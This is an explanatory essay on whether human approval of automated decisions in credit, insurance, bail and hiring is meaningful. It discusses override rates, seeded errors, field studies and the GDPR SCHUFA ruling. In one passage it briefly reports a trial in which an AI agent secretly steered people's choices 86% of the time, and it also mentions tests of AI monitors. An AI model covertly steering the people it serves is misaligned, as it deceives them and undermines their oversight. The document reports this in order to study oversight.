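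Individuals took much less of the blame in the financial cases. Regulators took action against Citigroup and Knight as firms, an Australian court held three companies liable for the CPDO, and patients sued Cigna and UnitedHealth. Elish's own counterexample, the Therac-25, suggests why. This 1980s radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The public learned of it nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already assigned the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are most exposed to blame in the days after a dramatic accident, whereas a wrong denial or a bad rating usually comes to light slowly. However, Elish is more concerned with public opinion than with legal liability, and Cigna's doctors did suffer in that respect. ProPublica printed the names and denial totals of three of them, although Muney's team had written the list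 used for the denials.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe "agency laundering", in which people use a technology to obscure their own responsibility. A doctor's sign-off lets a company answer that charge. When STAT reported that an algorithm was driving denials, UnitedHealth said that medical directors made them. It could not have said so if it had removed the doctors' formal authority.

### When a rarely used veto still works

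Suppose two managers approve everything their staff propose. The first manager's staff know what she would refuse and never propose it, while the second manager's staff have learned that she notices nothing. Their approval records look the same. If the first manager decides she is only a figurehead, she may start rejecting good proposals to prove that she matters, and her staff will stop trying to anticipate her wishes. If the second believes her veto works, she may choose her staff or software carelessly, expecting to catch any problems later.

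Aghion and Tirole explain why a superior might not overrule a subordinate even when she knows better. She deals with many subordinates in turn, and most of the choices she dislikes do her little harm. Overruling every such choice would benefit her each time, but it would give later subordinates less reason to look for projects. She may therefore do better with a reputation for stepping in only "in important matters". Her restraint depends on the benefit she gets in future dealings, since in a single encounter she would overrule the subordinate whenever she knew better.

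An approver might need to veto very few projects, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 projects, 90 would each lose the firm $1,000 and ten would each lose $100,000. Stopping a project costs $5,000, so she should stop only the ten. Her override rate would be only 1%, but she would prevent $1 million of the $1.09 million in losses at a cost of $50,000.

A signature can be useful even if it prevents nothing. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists accountability as one role of a person in an automated process, separate from correcting bias. Holding the signer accountable is fair only if their responsibility matches their control. Aghion and Tirole mention a view, then gaining ground among legal specialists, that superiors should be more liable when they oversee fewer activities. By that standard, a doctor who signed 60,000 denials in a month would bear less responsibility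 than a committee member who rated one bond.

The veto can prevent harm only if the approver recognises a dangerous proposal. The manager in the example has to tell the ten projects from the 90, but a doctor approving a PxDx batch had nothing to help make such a distinction. She also has to be able to refuse without being punished, which naviHealth's former case managers say they could not do. And she has to stay competent through long periods when nothing goes wrong. The New York Stock Exchange's market makers managed this in the Flash Crash, helped by an automatic pause that signalled when to act.

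Deterrence needs someone who foresees a refusal and wants to avoid it, and it works best when everybody knows in advance what counts as wrong. Aghion and Tirole say that more checking makes people behave better in such cases, which include embezzlement and tax evasion. When nobody yet knows which project is best, more checking mainly discourages people from finding out. Someone who foresees the check may also aim only to pass it, as ABN Amro did when it worked out which inputs would get its CPDO an AAA rating.

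A loan officer's right to reject an applicant doesn't change the applicant's credit score. So if officers almost never override the score, either nearly all the recommendations were acceptable or the officers let bad ones through. Wagner thinks that a person who very rarely disagrees with a machine probably has too little control over the decision. That is a reasonable suspicion unless there is separate evidence that the model is good, though it would be unfair to a manager who rarely overrules her staff because they anticipate her objections. A veto can influence the people who build the model, but only if someone tells them which recommendations the reviewers rejected and why.

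## Which signs show that an approval has become ceremonial?

Suppose a model decides 10,000 cases a month and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. Two reviewers each review a month's cases and override 100. The first catches 80 errors and overrules 20 sound decisions. The second picks her 100 cases at random, so she catches about two errors and overrules about 98 sound decisions. If every case has only two possible answers, overruling a sound decision creates a new error.

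| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors caught, out of 200 | 80 (40%) | 2 (1%) |
| Sound decisions overruled, out of 9,800 | 20 (0.2%) | 98 (1%) |
| Wrong decisions after review | 140 | 296 |

With no reviewer there would have been 200 wrong decisions, so the second reviewer makes things worse. Yet the two override rates are identical.

Signal detection theory explains how this can happen. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check other work, separates a reviewer's sensitivity from her criterion. Sensitivity (d′) is how well she can tell flawed work from sound work, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem she needs before she rejects something. Sensitivity is usually calculated as d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound decisions overruled), where z converts a share into standard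 deviations on a normal curve. The first reviewer's d′ is about 2.6 and the second's is zero. An override rate depends on both sensitivity and the criterion, so it can rise because a reviewer has become more suspicious, even if she is no better at spotting errors.

### Override rates

The override rate does limit how many errors a reviewer can have caught. Someone who overrides five cases in this queue must have missed at least 195 errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. That is fair for a long record, but a batch of 50 cases from this model has a 36% chance of containing no errors, so a reviewer could check a short batch carefully and have nothing to override.

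This comparison requires a separate estimate of how often the model is wrong. Without one, a low override rate is weak evidence that approval has become ceremonial, because an attentive reviewer would also rarely override a good model. If the model erred in only 0.05% of cases, a perfect reviewer would override five out of 10,000. The 10% guideline that American bankers believed in did not account for the model's error rate.

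A reviewer may also have good reason to defer. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the question of how often doctors who are right 80% of the time could spot the mistakes of a system that is right 90% of the time. If there are two possible diagnoses and the mistakes are independent, the two will disagree in 26% of cases. The system will be right in 69% of those, so a doctor who knew only this would be right most often by never overriding it.

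### Time per case and hours available

Time per case is most useful when it is too short for a real review. A Cigna doctor who averaged 1.2 seconds per denial can't have read the files. Longer times are harder to interpret. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. The time people spent was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy. When the researchers sorted people into four groups by speed and adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other factors, the slower groups missed fewer errors but also changed more figures that were right.

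Reviewers can also speed up without becoming careless. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the requirements for a ruling against someone who hadn't responded to the lawsuit. With software help, they were 6% more accurate and took over 25% less time.

How long should a reviewer take? Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works this out for a simple case. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. An error costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if she doesn't. If the model's error rate is q, she should check each case for

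κ ln(q/q†) minutes, where q† = κ/(c − R),

and shouldn't check at all if q is below q†. With Lijo's illustrative values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold q† is 0.85%. She should spend about 12 minutes on each case from a model that errs 10% of the time, about four minutes if it errs 2% of the time, and none if it errs 0.8% of the time.

A falling time per case may therefore mean that the model has improved, or that the reviewer wrongly believes it has. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing nine figures each. When he told it that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, instead of none. The experiment involved no people, so it supports the logic of the theory more than any claim about human reviewers.

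A manager can compare the hours available with the hours needed without watching anybody work. At five minutes a case, the queue of 10,000 needs about 833 hours a month, or about five full-time reviewers. If the firm employs only one, she has less than a minute per case. That is strong evidence of overload, but her review may still be meaningful, because she can spend more time on some cases than on others. In 160 hours she could spend five minutes on each of about 1,900 cases and approve the rest unread. If she chose those cases at random, they would contain only about 38 errors, so to catch 80 she would need a good way of picking suspicious cases.

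People don't always ration their time like this. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), workshop participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Sending reviewers fewer cases may help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates reviewers who tire as they approve more requests, and finds that asking them to approve every action can be less safe than asking about fewer.

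### Whether the reviewer knows anything the model doesn't

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether the clues to a problem reach the reviewer and whether she can notice them. Anyone can check the first by looking at what is on her screen. The second is harder, but Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for it. They used the records of 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had admitted some and sent others home. A standard risk score for such patients uses nine facts, including pulse and blood pressure. The test works like this:

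1. Pair up patients for whom all nine facts are the same.
2. Pick out the pairs in which the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two turned out to need hospital care.
3. Count how often the doctors admitted the right one. If they knew nothing useful beyond the nine facts, they should have managed it about half the time.

Of 1,000 pairs, 44 met the conditions in the second step, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them. The doctors evidently knew something that the score left out. The score doesn't include whether a patient takes blood thinners, for example.

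The same doctors were right about only 55% of patients overall, while a rule of admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right about 79%. (The rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed hospital care, compared with about 1% for the doctors.) So a reviewer can have valuable information and still be less accurate than the model. A reviewer without extra information can also be useful if she catches a typing error or a rule that the software has misapplied.

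### Bank managers whom an algorithm could predict

A reviewer may seem to add nothing if software can predict her decisions from data the model already had. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) tested this in *Managers Versus Machines*, using 37,449 credit ratings that a large American bank gave to 4,414 business borrowers between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard first rated each borrower from 1 (safest) to 15, and a risk manager then set the final rating. The managers kept about 55% of the scorecard's ratings, changed 28% to a riskier rating and changed 17% to a safer one.

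Harding and Vasconcelos trained several algorithms on part of the data and used them to predict the managers' final ratings in the rest. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It matched the manager's exact rating 95.9% of the time, and 94.6% when they withheld the scorecard's rating. When they trained it on each year separately, the match rate rose from 91.2% in 2010 to 96.4% in 2018. They suggest that the bank could get very similar ratings faster and more cheaply without the managers.

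The 95.9% may be too high. The average borrower appears more than eight times in the data, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers kept each borrower's ratings together when they split it. If they didn't, the algorithm could have recognised a company from details such as its industry and repeated an earlier rating, which might explain how it still got 85% right without the scorecard or any financial figures. Some inputs were also people's graded opinions, for instance of how a company's management had handled a downturn. These mattered less, since removing all of them, along with facts such as the industry, lowered the full model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

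Even if the figure is right, the managers' approval wasn't necessarily ceremonial. They changed 45% of the ratings they were given, and the algorithm could predict the changes because it had learned from them. If they had decided to treat restaurants more harshly, the ratings would have changed, and the algorithm's predictions would have been wrong until someone retrained it. A person who applies a clear policy consistently is predictable but still in control. High predictability suggests that the managers rarely used facts missing from the bank's records and that software could do the routine part of their job, but it doesn't show who set the policy.

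The upward trend is more suggestive. Harding and Vasconcelos say managers may have come to rely more on the scorecard, or the scorecard may have improved, but they can't tell which from their data. They also didn't use the borrowers' defaults, so they can't say whether the managers' changes were right.

### What it costs to disagree

In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The extra step discouraged corrections, so the second group missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

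One sign is that approving is easier than objecting, which an organisation can measure by counting the clicks, minutes and extra signatures that each requires. At Citigroup, a trader could dismiss 711 warnings with one choice. The organisation should also ask what happens to people who disagree often. If one answer is harder or riskier to give, a tired or nervous reviewer will lean towards the other. There can be a good reason for the difference, since a bank that asks for a written explanation of each override may want a record that it can check later.

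### Changing or removing the model

If reviewers contribute nothing, their approvals will follow whatever the model recommends. An organisation could test this by showing several reviewers the same case with different recommendations. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial of this sort, in which 86% of the time people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. Replacing a model with a new version, as mortgage lenders' software suppliers did, provides a similar test without deception. The New York Stock Exchange ran the reverse test when it closed its floor, which removed the people instead of changing the model.

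Reviewers whose decisions change sharply when the model is replaced may be acting sensibly, because they should follow better advice. The results of taking the model away are also hard to interpret. Reviewers must then do all the work themselves in the same hours, so they may do badly even if they had been checking the model's work carefully.

In a milder version, the reviewer records her own judgement before she sees the model's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the share was above 25%. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Those 38 cases are examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. They make up about 7% of all assessments,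 but the AI's advice was right in some of the 560, so the pathologists must have followed wrong advice in more than 7% of the cases where they received it. Time pressure didn't make such errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them larger.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design with cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. These results may overstate how readily ordinary reviewers reject advice, because the participants had already given an answer and had a reason to stick to it, unlike a reviewer who sees the recommendation first.

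### Planting errors in the queue

A seeded case contains a known error and is put into a reviewer's queue to see whether she notices it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American regulators already require such tests in other fields. Airport screeners see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows.

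The test needs few cases. If a manager plants 20 errors in the queue of 10,000, the first reviewer should catch about eight, and the chance that she misses them all is about 1 in 27,000. The second reviewer would miss them all about 82% of the time. Twenty cases are too few to measure a catch rate precisely, but they are enough to distinguish a real review from an empty one. The manager shouldn't expect a reviewer to catch every error. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who spends the optimal amount of time checking would catch only 58% of the errors of a model that is wrong 2% of the time.

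The result depends on which errors the manager plants. Participants in the emissions study caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers copied from the wrong place in a table, but only 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. A test made up of typing mistakes would have overstated how well they checked. Omissions may be harder still. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that objected to everything could have scored well.

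Planted errors also reveal inattention that other measurements miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a defect that an automatic check caught, and sometimes it had a defect that passed every check. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, pulse, typing and mouse movements. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but when every check passed they often missed the defect while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A reviewer can therefore look at the right screen, follow the right steps and sincerely report being careful without having evaluated the work.

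Pistillo and colleagues expect tests with planted errors to overstate how many real errors reviewers catch, because people who suspect a test are likely to try harder. A poor score is therefore more informative than a good one. AI companies have let outsiders plant failures to test their automated monitors, but have published no comparable test of the human reviewers who back up those monitors.

### Which measures settle the question

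The quickest way to tell the two reviewers apart is to have an expert re-examine their overrides. At five minutes each, 100 overrides take about a day. The expert would find that the first reviewer was right 80 times and the second twice. This check doesn't show what either reviewer missed, so the manager also needs the seeded cases. To know how many overrides to expect, the manager needs the model's true error rate. A holdout like the life insurers' can provide it, as long as the people who decide those cases don't see the model's recommendation.

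Holdouts include the kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, but they need large samples when errors are rare. By the rule of thumb Lijo uses, showing with 95% confidence that a model errs in under 1% of cases takes about 300 consecutive error-free cases. Checking a sample of approved cases would also be a poor way to compare the two reviewers. The first leaves 120 errors among her 9,900 approvals and the second leaves 198, so a sample of 500 would contain about six errors for the first and about ten for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

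Together the three measures cover most situations. If the holdout shows that the model rarely errs and the reviewer catches most of the seeded cases, her low override rate is a good sign. If the model rarely errs but she misses the seeded cases, her approval is ceremonial, though it does little harm until the model gets worse. If the model errs often and she misses the seeded cases, or if her overrides are no better than random, her approval protects nobody.

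An organisation that can't plant errors can instead record whether real errors come to light during review or only afterwards, though this is a weaker test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep such a record for defects in AI-written work. The same record would help in lending or insurance where mistakes eventually surface, as bad loans do. It would miss mistakes that never surface, such as a bank's refusal of a good borrower or an insurer's wrongful denial that the patient never appealed.

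| Sign | Data needed | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very few overrides | Decisions, recommendations and the model's error rate | The model is good |
| Little time per case | Time logs | The cases are easy, or the reviewer has better tools |
| Too few hours for the queue | Staffing, number of cases and time for a proper review | The reviewer concentrates on the risky cases |
| Reviewer adds no information | Model inputs, human decisions and later outcomes | She catches mistakes in the data or the rules |
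| Software can predict her decisions | Past decisions and the model's inputs | She applies a clear policy consistently |
| Disagreeing costs more than agreeing | Steps, time and consequences for each answer | The extra step discourages careless overrides |
| Decisions change when the model does | Decisions on similar cases before and after | The new model is better |
| Reviewer misses seeded cases | Planted errors and her response to each | The planted errors were harder than real ones |

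## Did decisions improve when people overruled the model?

Judging a reviewer's overrides requires comparing what happened after each one with what would have happened if the organisation had followed the model. The second outcome can't be observed in any single case.

In the earlier example, officers approved 40 applicants below the cutoff and refused 30 above it, at a lender that earns $100 on a good loan and loses $2,000 on a bad one. If 39 of the 40 repay, those approvals earned $1,900, while the model would have refused all 40 and earned nothing. The 30 refused applicants never got loans, so the lender can't know how many would have defaulted, or whether the overrides made money overall. If all 30 would have repaid, refusing them cost $3,000, and the overrides lost $1,100 overall. If two would have defaulted, refusing the 30 saved $1,200, and the overrides gained $3,100.

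A lender can test whether its officers or the model make more profitable decisions by randomly assigning each application to one or the other and comparing the total profit from each group. Random assignment makes the two groups of applicants similar on average. Refused applicants earn the lender nothing in either group, so the lender doesn't need to know whether they would have repaid.

### Underwriters against software

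An American company that buys car loans from dealers ran almost this experiment. From the end of 2012, it randomly assigned each application to a human underwriter or to software that did all the underwriting. The borrowers mostly had poor credit. *Rise of the Machines*, the published study, reports that the software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often, both in relative terms. An earlier draft, *Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), covers about 140,000 loans and puts the fall in defaults at 1.6 percentage points, from 23.5%.

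The underwriters did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complicated ones, where defenders of human judgement would have expected them to do better. Their commission may explain part of this. The company was competing with three to ten other lenders for each loan, so a generous offer helped an underwriter win the business. For high-risk borrowers, the company restricted loans above 125% of the car's value. Underwriters were more than six times as likely as the software to accept loans just below that limit, and the loans they accepted there were 40% more likely to default within three years.

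This is strong evidence that software can underwrite better than people, but it doesn't test overrides, because the software replaced the underwriters instead of advising them. Jansen and colleagues also had no data on refused applications, but they argue that the software wasn't simply more selective, since it ended up with roughly as many loans as the underwriters did.

### Lenders with a slider

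Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, came closer to testing overrides. They studied 428 suppliers that lend to business customers by letting them pay later. A company called Credit2B gave these suppliers a credit score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. In November 2018 the researchers randomly chose about half of the suppliers to receive an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the limit. The instructions were to use it if they had private information, meaning facts about the customer that the model lacked.

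The suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the others. Over the next two months, the share of credit that their customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% more. Nearly all of this gain came from privately owned customers with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

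Discretion made late payment worse among customers that many suppliers competed for. But the suppliers with the slider also gained more orders, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. The model predicted only late payment, so a supplier who overruled it to keep a valuable customer wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

Two months is a short time, and a late payment is often not a loss. The suppliers without the slider could also depart somewhat from the recommendation, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board, although random assignment limits how much that could have affected the result.

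The car loans and the slider seem to have had opposite results because the people involved knew different things. Car underwriters worked mostly from the application, as the software did, whereas suppliers dealt with their customers directly. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found a similar pattern at a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers made the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more "soft" information, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

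### Judges and hiring managers

The most detailed study of overrides comes from outside finance. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. In each case, a risk score recommended releasing or detaining the defendant before trial, and a judge made the decision. The law tells the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

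A detained defendant can't miss a court date, just as a refused borrower can't default. The researchers dealt with this in three steps:

1. They used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random, so that each judge saw similar defendants.
2. Some judges released nearly everyone with scores up to a given level. The later conduct of those defendants gives an estimate of what the defendants whom stricter judges detained would have done.
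3. For each judge, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the score had chosen whom to release, while releasing the same share of defendants as she did.

The last condition matters because a judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, even if she chooses them badly.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding at random.

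The more and less successful judges overrode the model equally often and in similar-looking cases. They apparently differed in how they used information the model didn't have. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

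Some judges do better than the score when they overrule it, which is an argument for keeping human judgement. But a court would have trouble acting on that, because Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges did better, but their estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify which ones.

A study of hiring managers found a similar result, though its data were weaker. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that used a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. Managers could ignore the rating. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for 6 to 7% less time. However, the managers weren't randomly assigned, and the data don't show job offers. If all of a manager's green applicants turned her down and she hired someone with a lower rating,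 she would appear to have overruled the test.

The study partly answers this, because managers sometimes passed over an applicant and then hired her in a later month. Green applicants who had to wait stayed 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants stayed 12% longer. Green applicants who had waited behind yellow ones stayed only 4% longer than them, a difference that could have been due to chance.

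### What newer AI changes

All of these data on overrides except Chen and colleagues' predate the spread of language models. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 people online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and were shown OpenAI's GPT-4o estimate of the probability that each statement was true.

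When the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had accepted its answer. When the estimate was close to 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI could do no better than chance. The researchers then tested letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and having people decide the rest. This got 74.9% of the answers right, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% when people had the final say on every case. Hiding the AI's estimate from the people who decided the uncertain cases made almost no difference (74.7%), so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI.

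People's main mistake was overconfidence in their own findings rather than distrust of the AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes an earlier experiment with a similar outcome, in which people who received an algorithm's advice predicted better than those who didn't, but still worse than the algorithm.

In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from the middle of that year, on a sample of 5,000 statements. They assumed people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's.

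| Who decides | Correct with GPT-4o | Correct with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything after seeing the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| The AI decides confident cases and people decide the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| *Share of cases that go to people in the mixed system* | *45.5%* | *13.9%* |

With the better model, giving people the final say on everything lowers accuracy by more than three percentage points, and even the best division of labour gains less than half a point over the AI alone. That gain is uncertain because, when the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. But the participants were amateurs checking public facts, which an AI can also look up. A better model doesn't automatically have private information, such as what a supplier heard from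 a customer on the telephone.

Putting pressure on reviewers may do little to improve their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Encouraging people to question the model looks more promising. In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers urged them to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically.

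### What average accuracy leaves out

The car-loan data cover 2013 to mid-2019, and the American economy grew throughout that period. So the data can't show whether the software or the underwriters would have done better in a recession.

An experiment at one lender also can't detect the danger of many lenders making the same mistake. Suppose that each of 20 lenders has a 5% chance of badly misjudging its loans in a given year. If they judge separately, about one lender a year gets into trouble. If they all use one model, nothing happens in most years, but about once in 20 years they all get into trouble together. The average number of lenders in trouble is the same, but the economy suffers more damage when it happens to all of them at once, as the shared mortgage rules suggested. Human reviewers reduce this risk only if they judge independently, which they aren't doing if they follow the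 model or all believe that house prices can't fall.

Conditions can also change so much that a model becomes unusable. In March 2020 the city in the bail study suspended its risk score after the pandemic stopped in-person interviews with defendants. The judges could carry on without it, but an organisation that had already dismissed its reviewers would have had nobody to make the decisions.

Fairness is harder to measure than accuracy. A lender that applies the same risk limit to everyone can still have different default rates for different groups, because one group may have more borrowers close to the limit. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, therefore compared profits instead. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%, which suggests the algorithm gave men slightly better terms than their risk justified.

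A human reviewer won't necessarily correct such a difference. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a system that flags uncertain predictions to a lender, and warns that the lender may then refuse applicants whom the model would have accepted. It also advises against assuming that overrides in applicants' favour will mainly help under-represented groups. Much depends on the reviewer, since the best bail judges were both fairer and more accurate than the score.

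Someone who could lose her liberty or her home may also deserve a chance to argue her case, even if listening to her doesn't improve the average decision. A human decision-maker doesn't guarantee that chance. The bail judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually took less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video, and the judge typically asked no questions. A defendant might get a better hearing by appealing to someone with time to listen, even if software had made the first decision.

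Someone must also be able to stop a failing system. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes that a loan officer or risk manager should make the final decision on each application and be able to pause the AI if it proves biased. But these are separate jobs, because an officer who approves one application at a time can hardly detect bias or drift in the scores. A lender could stop requiring a person to approve each application and still have someone who can pause the AI.

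### Removing the reviewer or changing the job

The case for removing the reviewer is strongest when the reviewer has the same data as the model, the model's confidence is high, and the organisation can measure the results. The car loans and the fact-checking experiment nearly meet these conditions. In such cases, having a person decide every file adds cost and probably makes the decisions worse.

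A few reviewers beat the model, but this is a weak argument for letting reviewers overrule it, since their employer may not be able to identify the good ones. It is easier to identify the kinds of case in which people tend to know more than the model, such as a private company with little public data. The evidence therefore favours changing the reviewers' task over removing them or leaving them to approve everything. They would decide cases where the model's prediction is uncertain or based on too little information, and would overrule it elsewhere only when they could point to a fact missing from its data.

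A theoretical result also supports limiting the reviewer's role. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules for combining a person's and a model's probability estimates into one decision. Any rule guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate of the two must practically always follow the same party. The paper suggests one workable exception, in which one party steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors. In that role, a reviewer would let most loans through but stop an obvious error such as a $444 billion share order.

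This job requires different skills. Huang and colleagues theorize that access to AI makes workers who are good at checking more valuable to their employer. Alex Moehring suggested in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that AI systems could also be trained to focus on information that people aren't already using.

The reviewer would still not be fully independent if she saw the model's recommendation first. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation, and found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. That is a reason to have the reviewer record her own view before she sees the recommendation, as the pathologists did.

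No study has yet followed this arrangement at a bank through a recession, so a lender would have to test it while using it. It could start by approving a random half of applicants like the 30 who passed the cutoff but whom its officers refused. On average, those loans will at least break even if the score is right about these applicants, and lose money if the officers are right.

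## What does the law require of a human who approves an automated decision?

A lender in the European Union that lets software decide the clear cases and gives its staff only the uncertain ones needs a legal ground for the decisions nobody reviews, even though this arrangement may well improve its decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

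Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person give her side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The word "solely" seemed to give companies an easy way to avoid these duties. If an employee confirmed each decision, a company could argue that the decision was no longer solely automated. At five seconds a case, one employee could confirm 10,000 refusals in about 14 hours. Wagner had this temptation in mind when he wrote about "quasi-automation".

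In a 2019 blog post, Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised its own guidance and that of the EU's privacy regulators on human review of automated decisions. Reviewers must weigh up the software's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. They need the "authority and competence" to go against it, and their involvement can't be a token gesture. If they routinely agree with the software and can't show that they really assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

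### A credit score that counted as a decision

Sometimes the company that produces a score doesn't make the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court (the CJEU), a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the German credit bureau SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

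If that was right, Article 22 was of little use to OQ. SCHUFA didn't have to explain the score because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. A German court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be the decision. The CJEU took the conditions of Article 22 in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
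2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. The parties agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was a form of automated profiling, so it met this condition.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority over OQ's loan, but the court placed the legal duties on SCHUFA, which had much of the real authority. SCHUFA could therefore produce such scores only if one of the three exceptions applied. The German court doubted that Germany's law on scoring was good enough, because it regulated how companies use scores and not how bureaus produce them.

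The CJEU's judgment relied on a finding that banks made very few low-side overrides, meaning loans to applicants whose scores were too low. The judgment doesn't discuss what the lender's staff did with the score. The court was asking whether the score had in effect settled the applicant's case, and a low override rate is good evidence that it had, though it doesn't prove that loan officers were careless.

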